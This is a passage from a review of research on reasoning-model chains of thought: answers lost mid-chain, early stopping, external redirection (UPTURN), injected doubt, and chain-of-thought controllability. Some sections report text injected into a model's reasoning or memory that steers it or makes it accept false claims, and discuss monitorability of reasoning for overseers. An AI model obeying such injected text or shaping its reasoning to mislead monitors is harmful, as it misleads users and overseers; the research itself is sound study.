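A model can also reach the right answer and then finish with a wrong one. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured how often this happens in small reasoning models on mathematics problems. They forced an answer every 512 tokens on a side branch, leaving the main chain undisturbed. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote eight chains on each of 367 problems from MATH-500. In 100 of the 2,936 chains (3.4%), a forced answer within the first 2,048 tokens was right but the final answer was wrong.

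This is a share of all chains, including those that never had the right answer. In another sample of 379 chains, all of which had produced a right forced answer by that point, 12 (3.2%) ended wrong. The researchers then ran four new continuations of each chain from the first point where it had the right answer. On average, 3.6% of the continuations lost it (margin of error 2.2% to 5.2%).

The losses were concentrated in a few cases. In 348 of the 379 chains, all four continuations kept the right answer. For the 12 chains that had originally ended wrong, only 47.9% of new continuations kept the right answer, compared with 98.0% for the rest. In the larger sample, ten problems accounted for 40% of all losses. A right forced answer on such a problem may have been a tentative guess, like the mid-guesses described earlier, so the model did not necessarily abandon an answer it had worked out.

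Other models lost right answers at similar rates, from 1.9% of chains for Qwen3.5-2B to 3.4% for a 7-billion-parameter R1 model on harder problems. The count depends partly on how often researchers force the model to answer. In 240 chains, they found five losses when they did so every 512 tokens and seven when they did so every 256.

If losses are this rare, stopping early cannot improve accuracy much. Zhou and colleagues tested an ideal rule that used the correct answers to stop each chain at its best checkpoint. It raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for the larger one. None of the realistic rules they tested improved accuracy while saving tokens. The larger gains that Wang and Zhu reported from early stopping may come partly from their vote among continuations, or from the larger models they tested.

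### A false correction that did not last

Zhou and colleagues also tried to make the 1.5-billion-parameter model abandon right answers. At 90 of the points where its forced answer was right, they inserted a sentence in which the model appeared to notice an earlier mistake and give a wrong answer as the correct one. The wrong answer was either one the model had given before on the same problem or a whole number next to the right answer.

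| After the false correction | Right answer | Inserted wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forced to answer at once | 32.2% | 64.4% |
| Left to continue | 93.6% | 5.0% |

Without the false correction, continuations from the same points reached the correct answer 94.4% of the time. The inserted sentence changed about two thirds of the forced answers but had almost no effect on the final answer when the model could continue. When forced to answer, the model probably just copied the last answer it had read, as small models did in Garcia's experiments. If it continued, it could still work from its earlier sound reasoning.

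In the base-16 problem, forced answers failed to show a change in the outcome, but here they changed while the outcome stayed the same. A system that stopped the chain whenever a forced answer changed would have stopped this model before it recovered from the false correction. The model was small and had already found the right answer to each problem, so recovery may be harder when the earlier reasoning is weak.

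### The chance of success along a chain

Whether a model should stop depends on two probabilities at the same point: that its forced answer is right, and that its final answer will be right if it continues. Zhou and colleagues call these the commitment, π, and the verdict, Φ. (Their "commitment" does not mean that the answer has stopped changing.) Stopping changes expected accuracy by

π − Φ

Two chains of thought may each have a 50% chance of reaching the right answer if the model continues, but if it had to answer immediately, it would be right 75% of the time in the first and 25% in the second. Stopping early would therefore raise accuracy in the first chain and lower it in the second. A probe that predicts only whether the final answer will be right cannot distinguish between these cases.

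The verdict has another property that affects how to read a chain's progress. Suppose 60% of continuations from a sentence end right. The next sentence might raise the figure to 90% or lower it to 30%, but if the model is equally likely to write either, the average is still 60%. In general,

average of Φ after the next step = Φ now

because the continuations counted before the step are the same ones that pass through it. Some chains improve and others get worse, but Φ has no average upward trend. Forced answers can have one, because further work lets the model finish a calculation.

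In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), Wolf, Wies and Shashua interrupted the reasoning of R1 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on AIME 2025 problems. At roughly every thousandth token, they made the model answer 100 times, with up to 1,024 tokens per reply. In chains that ended right, the share of right answers usually rose in several steps, with occasional setbacks. In chains that ended wrong, it stayed low and fluctuated. A rise is almost inevitable in chains selected for ending right, so the more informative finding is that it rarely came in a single jump.

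The researchers also cut successful chains at each "Wait" and measured how far the share of right answers, p, had moved since the previous one:

change = log[(pₜ + 0.01)/(pₜ₋₁ + 0.01)]

Most changes were small, some were negative, and a few were large gains. Text beginning with "Wait" can therefore help or hurt, but the reflection itself may not be responsible, because each interval also contains all the ordinary work up to the next "Wait". Leaving out failed chains also hides cases where a model reconsidered and never recovered. The logarithm exaggerates changes near zero. Going from 0 to 2 correct answers in 100 scores 1.1, while going from 50 to 100 scores 0.7.

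### Why finding the first error matters

Wolf and colleagues also offer a theory of when reconsidering should beat starting again. They treat a long chain as a series of attempts at a problem with n steps and up to W options at each. After a failed attempt, the model marks one step as wrong, which makes it less likely to take that step again:

new score = original score − η × (number of times marked)

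With η = 0.5, five marks cut the step's odds relative to an unmarked alternative to about 8% of what they were.

The benefit depends on which step the model marks as wrong. A problem with n = 20 steps and two options at each has about a million complete paths. Rejecting the last step of a path eliminates only that path, while rejecting a wrong first step eliminates half of all paths. The researchers prove that if a model marks only errors in the second half until it has ruled them all out, its chance of choosing the right first step does not improve during the first 2^(n/2) attempts, or 1,024 in this example. If it finds the earliest error often enough, the number of attempts it needs grows only about as fast as n × W. Finding the error a few steps late still helps, but the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the delay.

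The theory assumes that the model knows when an attempt has failed. Recognizing failure may be the main difficulty in practice, since *First Try Matters* found that most reflections confirm the existing answer. When Wolf and colleagues planted one mistake in each of several chains of arithmetic, Qwen3-4B-Instruct often identified the exact step, but they had told it that there was a mistake to find.

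The theory also assumes that a model never resumes a path it has rejected, but real models often do. Under ordinary sampling on AIME 2025, such loops appeared in 48% of failed chains from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 38% from the 7-billion model and 28% from the 14-billion model. When the models always picked the most likely token, the rates were 83%, 52% and 44%. These loops are direct evidence that models fail to leave a wrong path, although a model may also loop because it has no better approach.

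### Locked in early or never settled

A reasoning chain can fail because the model takes a wrong path early and stays on it, or because it never settles on a path. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (*How Language Models Fail*, 2026) call these committed failure and persistent uncertainty. They looked for both using five signals based on the model's next-token probabilities. The last column of the table gives each signal's value for an invented position where three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.46 and 0.04.

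| Signal | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | −Σ p log p, the spread of the probabilities | 0.83 |
| Margin | Highest probability minus second highest | 0.04 |
| Negative log-likelihood | −log of the highest probability | 0.69 |
| Nucleus size | Fewest tokens that together reach 0.9 | 2 |
| Near-ties | Share of tokens at least 90% as likely as the top one | 2 of 3 |

The researchers took the mean and maximum of each signal over the first 128 to 2,048 tokens and over the whole chain. They trained a simple classifier on these ten numbers to predict wrong answers, and scored it by PR-AUC, which is 1 for perfect prediction and equals the failure rate for guessing. They called the failures committed if the classifier did better on an early part of the chain than on all of it, and persistent if it did best on the whole chain.

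These labels apply to a model's results on a whole question set, or on one difficulty level of it, not to individual chains. Thoria and colleagues classed 14 of the 23 combinations of model and question set or difficulty level as committed and nine as persistent. GPT-OSS-20B's failures were committed on MATH-500 and persistent on GPQA-Diamond. The study had no chains whose type was known independently, so it gives no accuracy figure for telling a locked chain from an unsettled one.

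The signals separate the two groups only weakly. In the committed group, the best early window beat the whole chain by 0.013 on average. One of the clearest cases was Gemma 4 31B on programming problems, where the first 256 tokens scored 0.430 and the whole chain 0.374. Thoria and colleagues stress that the difference was positive in all 14 committed cases, but they had defined the group by a positive difference. Picking the best of several windows also makes a small positive difference likely by chance.

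Even a real decline after the early window does not necessarily mean that the model had locked in, because averaging over more tokens can dilute an early warning sign whatever the model does next. The researchers also argue that a committed model will repeat the same wrong answer, which would make agreement between samples a poor guide to whether an answer is right. They compared agreement among 15 answers with the token signals for three models on GPQA-Diamond, including one classed as committed. Agreement predicted failure far better in all three, with a PR-AUC of about 0.78 against 0.42. This is evidence against the idea that a committed model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample.

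*The Image Still Has a Say* measures early lock-in more directly because it counts individual chains. In 33.8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors, the final wrong option led from the midpoint of the reasoning or earlier. But a lead may be too small to count as a firm decision. On average, the right option began slightly ahead, at 0.285 to 0.268, and after a quarter of the reasoning the wrong option was ahead, at 0.285 to 0.266. The study also counted only wrong answers. If the final option takes an equally early lead in a third or more of right answers, an early lead does not indicate error.

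The model still had information that could have corrected its error. At the end of the reasoning, replacing the image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one lowered the right option's score by 0.074 and the wrong option's by 0.015. The real image raised the right option's score more than the wrong one's, even though the written reasoning had put the wrong option ahead.

### Why long chains fail more often

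Accuracy often falls as chains get longer, but hard questions produce both longer chains and more wrong answers. Models tend to finish easy problems early and correctly, so the chains still running after several thousand tokens are mostly attempts at hard ones. The fall in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that models reason themselves into errors or get stuck.

Suppose ten chains are running at token 2,000 and seven have the right forced answer. Five of those seven then finish, so two of the remaining five are right. One of the wrong chains later switches to the right answer, making three of five right at token 4,000. Accuracy among running chains has fallen from 70% to 60%, even though the only answer that changed went from wrong to right.

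Zhou and colleagues separate the two effects. With M for accuracy among the chains still running, and T and T′ for an earlier and a later point,

M(T′) − M(T) = [change within the chains that reach T′] + [change from other chains finishing]

In the invented example, the first term is 60 − 40 = +20 points and the second is 40 − 70 = −30. The table gives some of the measured values, in percentage points, mostly from token 2,048 to 4,096.

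| Model and questions | Overall change | Within the same chains | From chains finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, MATH-500 | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B, MATH-500 | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MATH-500 | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, OlympiadBench | −4.4 | +7.3 | −11.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, MATH-500, tokens 4,096 to 16,384 | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

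Where overall accuracy fell, it fell because other chains had finished. The chains that kept going improved on average, although the gain in the last row is within the margin of error. Each gain is wrong answers corrected minus right answers lost. The gains also include calculations that the model had not finished at the earlier point.

Part of the apparent harm from length comes from token limits. The 4,096-token limit cut off 41% of the chains from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and these made up the longest groups. Accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every additional 512 tokens across all chains, but by only 2.4 points among chains that finished on their own.

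The same selection problem affects claims about lock-in, because a model may settle early on a wrong answer to a question it could not have solved anyway. Researchers could test for this by comparing continuations of a failed chain with fresh attempts at the same question. If the fresh attempts succeed much more often, the earlier text is making the model less accurate. If they fail just as often, the question is probably too hard for the model, and starting over would not help.

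## Redirecting a chain of thought from outside

Moving a model off a wrong path requires detecting that the chain is going wrong, choosing where to cut it, and choosing what to insert before the model continues. The insertion can be text or, as in the steering experiments described earlier, a change to the activations. It helps to judge the three tasks separately, because a system may spot errors reliably but insert a sentence that doesn't change the model's reasoning, or it may redirect chains that were already right.

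### A new message at a chosen point

Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, built a system called UPTURN that performs all three tasks. They began with failed chains from Qwen3-4B on AIME 2026 problems. At ten evenly spaced points in each chain, they sampled 16 continuations and measured the share that reached the correct answer. In the chains they show, this share was high at first, then dropped sharply and stayed low. They suggest that the drop may mark where the reasoning went wrong, and that the best place to cut the chain is just before it.

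In chains chosen because they failed, the success rate of continuations must fall, from close to that of a fresh attempt at the start to near zero by the end. The sharpness of the drop is more informative, but the token limit could also explain it. The prefix and continuation share 8,192 tokens, so a continuation that starts nine tenths of the way through a chain that filled the limit has about 820 tokens left and may run out of room. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes a larger test of the same kind, with 32 continuations from every tenth of a wrong answer on each of 131 problems.

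Another drawback of late cuts is that, in Iwase and colleagues' examples, a model that rewrote the last quarter of a flawed chain usually continued the same mistaken reasoning.

Jeon and colleagues then tried different insertions at the same cuts. When they added "Wait", "Hmm", "turtle" or "Solve with a different way." to the model's own reasoning, the success rate stayed close to the rate with no insertion. When they ended the model's turn and sent the same words as a new user message, the success rate rose substantially. They suggest that a model may treat inline text as part of its own thinking, but a user message as an instruction from someone else.

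To choose the cut, UPTURN uses a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which reads the question and the chain and produces activations at each paragraph break. A network with about 130,000 parameters turns these into a score for each break, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. During training, the system samples up to eight cuts from a failed chain, sends the message "Resolve this concisely." at each one, and runs eight continuations per cut. The reward for a cut is the share of its continuations that reach the right answer. Cuts with a reward above the average for those sampled from the same chain become more likely. Nobody has to label the errors, because the network learns from the results of the cuts and not from the location of the mistake. Training changes only the scoring network and leaves the reasoning model as it was.

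Another small network detects likely failures by estimating whether a finished answer is right. Chains with no readable answer automatically score zero and count as failures. UPTURN cuts each flagged chain at the highest-scoring break, sends the message, and lets the model use the remaining tokens. The new answer replaces the old one.

UPTURN raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 55.3% across four reasoning models and six sets of mathematics problems. The first figure is for 32 ordinary chains per problem, and the second is for 16 chains that UPTURN corrected at most once each. The gain ranged from 11.5 points for QwQ-32B to 30.3 for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B. A cutting network trained on one model's chains worked almost as well on another's, with an average gain of 17.2 points, compared with 18.2 when the same model was used for both. The system also raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by 13 to 19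 points without retraining.

### Wrong or merely unfinished

The limit of 8,192 tokens is tight for long competition problems, and the inserted message asks the model to be concise. UPTURN may therefore have helped many chains to finish rather than to abandon a wrong approach. Jeon and colleagues do not report how many of the failures were unfinished chains, but their appendices show that a large share must have been.

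In a timing test on AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B wrote 122,881 tokens across 16 ordinary chains, an average of about 7,680 per chain. That average is so close to the token limit that at least three quarters of the chains must have exceeded 6,144 tokens, and many probably hit the limit. The corrections averaged only about 2,700 tokens.

Raising the limit gives the clearest evidence. The table shows UPTURN's advantage over ordinary chains in percentage points, averaged over the six problem sets.

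| Model | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 24,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14.1 | 5.3 | none |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.9 | 5.0 | none |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 30.3 | 18.2 | 7.0 |

Doubling the limit alone raised the accuracy of ordinary chains by more than 20 points. At three times the limit, the two Qwen3 models did as well or slightly better without UPTURN, and the DeepSeek model's gain from it fell from 30.3 points to 7.0. Across the three models, only about 11% of the original gain remained, which is a reasonable estimate of the share that came from leaving a wrong path. Jeon and colleagues did not report this test for QwQ-32B.

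The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Some DeepSeek chains may have run out of tokens even at the highest limit, which would make 11% too high. But extra tokens give an unaided model time to leave a wrong path, so at 8,192 tokens UPTURN may have redirected some chains that would have recovered with more. The researchers also trained the cutting network for the shortest limit and did not retrain it for longer ones.

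Messages and inline text differ in who appears to be speaking, but also in that the researchers close the model's thinking block before sending a message, whereas inline text leaves the model inside its unfinished reasoning. For the DeepSeek model, the new reply also begins with an empty thinking block, so the model goes straight to writing out a solution. An empty message and a message reading "Turtle" each raised accuracy above that of ordinary chains in all three models tested. The best message was a request for concision. These results would be expected if the new turn mainly prompted the model to finish.

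Comparisons with other methods fit the same explanation. AlphaOne and CyclicReflex encourage words such as "wait" while a model is writing, and Jeon and colleagues used both methods to redo the flagged chains, starting again from the question. With 8,192 new tokens per correction, UPTURN beat CyclicReflex by 18 points on Qwen3-4B and 20 on Qwen3-8B. With 16,384, its lead shrank to about 2 points and 1 point, since CyclicReflex's earlier failures came largely from running out of tokens before it finished.

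In the published example, the model seems largely to start afresh after the intervention. Qwen3-4B was asked to find the side length of a hexagon from the triangle formed by extending three of its sides. Its original chain kept rechecking which lines were parallel, and the inline instruction did not stop this. UPTURN cut the chain 17% of the way through and sent its message. The model then restated the problem, worked through it again and reached the right answer, 80.

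Still, the retained text seems to have some value, because the learned cut did better on average than a fresh attempt, a random cut, or the same message with no reasoning kept. Telling whether the successes came from redirecting a chain or from letting it finish would require separate success rates for chains that had ended in a wrong answer and chains that had not ended.

The same difficulty affects other work on cutting chains of thought short. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) gives an arithmetic example in which a model fails after reading a whole chain but succeeds after reading only the sound beginning. The failing answer had hit a 192-token limit, and the paper acknowledges that the example shows an effect of length as well as the benefit of removing a bad ending.

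Asking a model to be brief can also lower its accuracy when it has enough tokens left to keep reasoning. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted reasoning models with requests such as "Please answer faster". Accuracy on hard mathematics and programming problems fell by up to 30%, often because a model abandoned its reasoning within a few tokens. "Resolve this concisely" may therefore help mainly when the model would otherwise run out of tokens.

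### Inline text or a new message

Wu and colleagues also compared inline text with new messages, but their insertions contained real information. They changed a problem while the model was working on it, for example by correcting the lowest possible score in a competition from 0 to 1. Although a system prompt had told the models to expect such updates, they often doubted that an inline update was genuine and kept working on the old problem. Late updates lowered accuracy by up to 60%.

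The researchers then followed the update with a few sentences in the model's voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This solved the problem on the two easier sets of mathematics questions and reduced it on the harder tasks. Inline updates with these added sentences did slightly better than new user messages, and both did better than inline updates without them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the messages, because Qwen3 supports only one thinking block and often mishandled the format after a new turn.

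In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), Chen, Su and colleagues tested whether the apparent speaker matters when the words stay the same. They planted a wrong claim in a model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96. They then repeated the claim word for word in a user message, a tool's output or a system note labelled as memory, and asked the model to audit its reasoning. In the control condition, they asked for the audit without repeating the claim.

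Models explicitly rejected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was moved to an outside source, and the increase was significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning barely raised the rejection rate. Starting the message with "Wait" did not explain the increase, since the claim usually worked as well or better without it.

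Final answers changed much less, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The models had often already worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. An outside speaker makes a model more likely to address an error openly, but this experiment does not show that it makes the answer more accurate. Each combination had only 30 problems. The two reasoning models with full results, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, gained less than most of the others because they already rejected many of the claims in the control condition.

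The apparent speaker also affected whether models accepted false claims. Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim from its own reasoning about 83% of the time, but adopted the same claim from an outside source at most 3.3% of the time. Adding one sentence that told the model to trust its memory without checking raised the rate for outside claims to 70%, so a channel that can correct a model can also introduce errors.

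Jeon and colleagues suggest that inline text fails to redirect a model because the model absorbs it as its own thought. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) shows that absorbed text can change the model's course. Researchers inserted a first-person statement into DeepSeek-R1's thinking. It said that R1 must leave Abraham Lincoln out of a list and that this was R1's own decision. R1 continued in the same voice and planned a list without him. The statement specified an action, whereas a model can resume the same line of thought after a bare "Wait".

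Even "Wait" can help models that seldom write it. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites Tsui's finding that adding the word reduced the self-correction blind spot of ordinary chat models by 89.3%. In the same experiments, adding "But" more than tripled accuracy on school mathematics with planted errors, to 61%. Reasoning models already write such words often, which may be why adding another made little difference to Qwen3-4B.

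A more informative insertion would include what went wrong. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a model trained to output a request to return to an earlier step. The software then removes the failed branch and inserts a short note with the reason it failed, the first action tried and the final error. If the software only removed the branch, this information would be lost and the model might repeat the mistake.

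### Doubt inserted at the first error

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) asked whether models fail to correct themselves because they miss their errors or because they cannot repair them. Four instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the 14.7-billion-parameter Phi-4) solved mathematics problems in numbered steps. After each step, they stated how confident they were in that step and in the whole solution so far.

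Theron started with 15,200 attempts and kept the problems that a model solved between 15% and 85% of the time, so that failure did not simply mean the problem was too hard for the model. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each chain with a reference solution and located the first error, which gave 2,017 chains with errors. On a benchmark with known errors, it found the exact step in 85 of 100 cases.

The models' stated confidence barely changed when they made mistakes. At the first wrong step, their average confidence that the chain was on track ranged from 95.1% to 99.9%. It fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. Among steps at the same position in a chain, confidence predicted whether a step was correct at close to chance, with an AUC between 0.500 and 0.561.

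Theron then cut chains just after the first wrong step, set both confidence figures to 10%, 50% or 95%, and sampled eight continuations for each setting. In another condition, Theron kept the model's own figures and added an inline sentence after them, "Wait, I think Step k contains an error", where k was the number of the step. The table shows the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

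| Model | Own confidence | 95% inserted | 10% inserted | "Wait" sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4 | 21.2 | 27.5 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 35.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6 | 4.7 | 8.4 | 13.3 |
| Phi-4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 43.0 |

Inserting 10% raised the correction rate by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points compared with inserting 95%, and by 1.8 to 21.5 points compared with the models' own figures. Phi-4's result of 24.5% is imprecise, with a margin of error from 12.5% to 38.0%, because it comes from only 25 chains.

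Unlike UPTURN's gains, these came mostly from the models abandoning wrong paths more often, with little due to more continuations finishing within the token limit. The limit was 1,024 tokens, and fewer than 2% of Qwen's and Mistral's continuations hit it in any condition. At most 12% of Llama's did, and the share was slightly higher with the 10% tag than with the 95% tag.

The "Wait" sentence worked best, although it was inline. Unlike the bare "Wait" that Jeon and colleagues tried, it stated that there was an error and named the step. Theron could name the step only because the judge had seen the reference solution, which a working system would not have. Even with this help, most continuations ended wrong, so these models have trouble repairing errors as well as detecting them.

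Theron repeated the experiment with an added rule that the models should re-examine earlier steps whenever their on-track confidence was below 50%. With the 10% tag, correction rose to 38.0% for Qwen, 32.5% for Llama, 9.4% for Mistral and 38.5% for Phi-4. With the rule, the tag worked nearly as well as the "Wait" sentence in every model except Mistral, even though the tag does not explain what is wrong.

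Doubt also made the models abandon sound reasoning. Theron inserted the same tags after correct steps in chains that had ended right, which brought the total to 27,568 continuations. Without the rule, the 10% tag lowered the share of continuations that still ended right by 3.5 to 18.1 points compared with the 95% tag. With the rule, the largest drop was 22.8 points, for Llama, from 76.2% to 53.4%. After the 10% tag, Llama's continuations showed signs of backtracking almost as often when the step was right (91.7%) as when it was wrong (92.3%).

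### How precise a detector must be

Whether to intervene depends on how often the detector is right when it raises an alarm, which is called its precision, π. Suppose an intervention raises the chance of a right answer by g after a wrong step and lowers it by l after a right one. The expected change per alarm is

πg − (1 − π)l

Intervening pays when this is above zero, so that πg > l − πl, and therefore

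π > l/(g + l)

For Llama without the added rule, the 10% tag raised correction from 10.6% to 20.8%, so g is 10.2 points. After correct steps, it lowered the share of right answers from 81.8% to 68.8%, so l is 13.0 points. The break-even precision is

13.0/(10.2 + 13.0) = 56.0%

If a detector with 60% precision raises 100 alarms, the 60 correct ones gain about 6.1 right answers and the 40 false ones lose 5.2, for a net gain of less than one. At 50% precision, 100 alarms produce a net loss of 1.4 right answers.

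| Model | Gain / loss without rule (points) | Break-even | Gain / loss with rule (points) | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3 / 3.5 | 36% | 15.0 / 5.8 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 / 13.0 | 56% | 15.9 / 22.8 | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7 / 7.6 | 67% | 2.5 / 11.0 | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 22.5 / 18.1 | 45% | 35.0 / 9.1 | 21% |

Telling a model to re-examine its work does not always help. The rule makes intervention easier to justify for Qwen and Phi-4 than for Llama and Mistral. Phi-4's low threshold of 21% is uncertain because the model's loss on correct steps could be due to chance.

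These thresholds may also be too low for real use. Theron measured gains and losses against the 95% tag and ran no untouched continuations after correct steps. Measured against Llama's own confidence figures, its gain shrinks to 7.4 points, and the break-even precision rises to about 64% if the loss stays the same. Theron also measured gains only for alarms exactly at the first error. Later alarms might repair less because the model would have built more on the mistake.

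A detector's precision depends partly on how common errors are. If one step in ten is wrong, a detector that catches 80% of wrong steps and wrongly flags 5% of right ones has a precision of 0.08/(0.08 + 0.045), or 64%, and would help Llama slightly. If one step in fifty is wrong, its precision falls to about 25%, and it would do more harm than good. A detector tuned on hard problems could therefore make a model worse on easy ones.

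False alarms also accumulate over a chain. With a 5% rate at each step, the chance of passing five correct steps without one is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%. Theron describes the remaining 22.6% as a loss of 22.6 points, which would be true only if every false alarm ruined the answer. Llama loses 13.0 points per false alarm, so the expected loss is about 3 points. That is still substantial compared with a gain of 10.2 points that applies only to chains with an error.

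The harm done by a false alarm varies with the intervention. When Jeon and colleagues had UPTURN redo every chain, including those whose answers looked right, average accuracy was 55.2%, almost the same as the 55.3% it reached with its detector. At that token limit, the detector saved computation but did not improve accuracy. The harm was greater where the answers were already good. In one test at twice the limit, UPTURN reworked solutions that the DeepSeek model had already revised once, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 87.0% to 82.0%.

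Existing detectors do not reliably reach the required precision. On one chain in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), the error detector found 87% of the errors with 60% precision. That precision would be just enough for Llama and too low for Mistral. On two other chains, the detector found every error but its precision was below 10%, mainly because it wrongly flagged one early statement and then everything that depended on it. Such cascades caused 44% of its false alarms. A system that acted only on the first flag would avoid most of them, but it would still interrupt a sound chain if that flag was wrong.

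Detecting an error is also different from predicting whether it will make the final answer wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted mistakes in arithmetic problems with two to four steps and trained probes on the activations of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The probes detected the planted mistakes almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.98, but were close to chance at predicting which ones would lead to a wrong final answer. Intervening on a mistake that the model would have overcome anyway carries the risks of intervention without the benefit.

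Goel and colleagues tested three interventions, each triggered when the probe flagged a likely error. Asking the model to recheck its work made correct chains wrong about as often as it corrected wrong ones, and so did regenerating the previous step. The safest method sampled several versions of the next step and kept the one whose activations the probe scored as least likely to indicate an error. On Llama-3.1-8B, it corrected four chains and made none wrong, which is encouraging but far too few to show that it is safe.

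## Instructing a model in advance how to reason

The interventions described so far act on a chain of thought that already exists. A user can also try to control a model's reasoning in advance, for example by telling it to think in Spanish or to avoid a certain word. Researchers call a model's ability to follow such instructions chain-of-thought controllability. It has little to do with the ability to abandon a wrong line of reasoning.

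A test of whether a model obeys instructions about how to reason scores the reasoning text and disregards the answer. Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24 and tells the model to end every sentence of its reasoning with "PING". One model writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 78 and that the total is 418, with "PING" after each sentence. It gets full marks despite its wrong answer. Another model makes the same mistake, then changes 78 to 68 and correctly answers 408, but it gets no marks because it never writes "PING".

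### Obedience in reasoning and in answers

The main test of this kind is CoT-Control, which OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced in March 2026. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the chain of thought. The problems cover science, expert-level exam questions, tool use and software repair. The instructions include using only lowercase letters, avoiding a keyword the problem naturally calls for, and adding a given word to every sentence. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

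In tests of 13 reasoning models, current frontier systems followed instructions about how to reason 0.1% to 15.4% of the time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model that OpenAI presumably did not count as current. The same models complied 37.8% to 69.3% of the time when the instructions applied to their final answers, so they generally understood them.

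The models often noticed when they had broken an instruction. In one case that The Decoder describes, GPT-5.2 had to avoid the word "XOR". It used the word several times, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already", and then used it four more times. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance by at most four percentage points. Automated searches for better prompts raised compliance on the instructions used in the search, but the gains mostly did not carry over to new kinds of instruction.

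OpenAI considers the low scores good news because overseers read chains of thought for signs of misbehavior. Reasoning that follows instructions is easier to direct, but its wording is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer.

### Longer chains, more chances to slip

In two families of open-weight models, larger models complied somewhat more often, although the effect tapered off at the largest sizes. Compliance fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell during reinforcement learning, by more than a factor of ten in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model trained on mathematics.

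Length alone could produce part of this pattern, because slips, like reasoning errors, accumulate over a chain. If a single slip breaks the rule and each sentence carries a 2% risk of one, a chain of 20 sentences complies 67% of the time and a chain of 200 sentences less than 2% of the time. The effect may be large in practice. GPT-5.2 scored 15.4% on one version of the test, but The Decoder reports a rate of 0.2% for chains of 10,000 characters, and 0.3% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Length may also explain some of the gap between final answers and chains of thought, since final answers are usually much shorter. Reinforcement learning often makes chains longer, which could account for some of OLMo's decline as well.

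But length can't be the whole explanation, because models also do badly on tests that give partial credit. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) scored most instructions by the share of the text that complied, so a chain in which eight of ten sentences contained the required word would score 80%. Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B still each averaged less than 10% across eight instructions.

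### Why the first word matters

Van Deventer and colleagues followed CoT-Control in sorting their eight instructions into additions, changes of style, and suppression. Three instructions asked the model to add a marker word at the start of each sentence, a marker at the end, or consecutive numbering. Three asked it to write in capital letters, Spanish, or "leetspeak", which replaces certain letters with digits. The other two asked it to avoid a specified word or the first person.

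They suspected that the trouble lay at the start. Without any instruction about its reasoning, Qwen3-32B gave "Okay" a probability of 99.89% as the first token, and OLMo gave it 99.52%. "Alright" took nearly all of the rest. With an instruction, the two words together still had a probability of 99.84% in Qwen and 99.77% in OLMo. The instruction raised the combined probability of all other openings from less than 0.01% to about 0.2%, but sampling would almost never reveal the change.

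For four of the instructions, including capitals and numbering, Van Deventer and colleagues found that the first violation in every failed chain from these two models was the opening token. This is weak evidence that the opening causes the later failure, because a model that isn't following a rule about capital letters will break it at the first opportunity. Showing causation requires changing the opening and seeing what follows.

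They did this in two ways. First, they supplied the beginning of a compliant reasoning chain, let the model continue, and scored only the continuation. The table shows Qwen3-32B's average compliance, in percent, with the instruction present throughout.

| Instruction | No tokens supplied | One token | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker before each sentence | 2 | 26 | 92 |
| Numbered sentences | 0 | 79 | 95 |
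| Marker after each sentence | 5 | 6 | 86 |
| Capital letters | 3 | 19 | 98 |
| Leetspeak | 2 | 87 | 97 |
| Spanish | 4 | 88 | 93 |
| Avoid a word | 25 | 23 | 32 |
| Avoid the first person | 9 | 11 | 71 |

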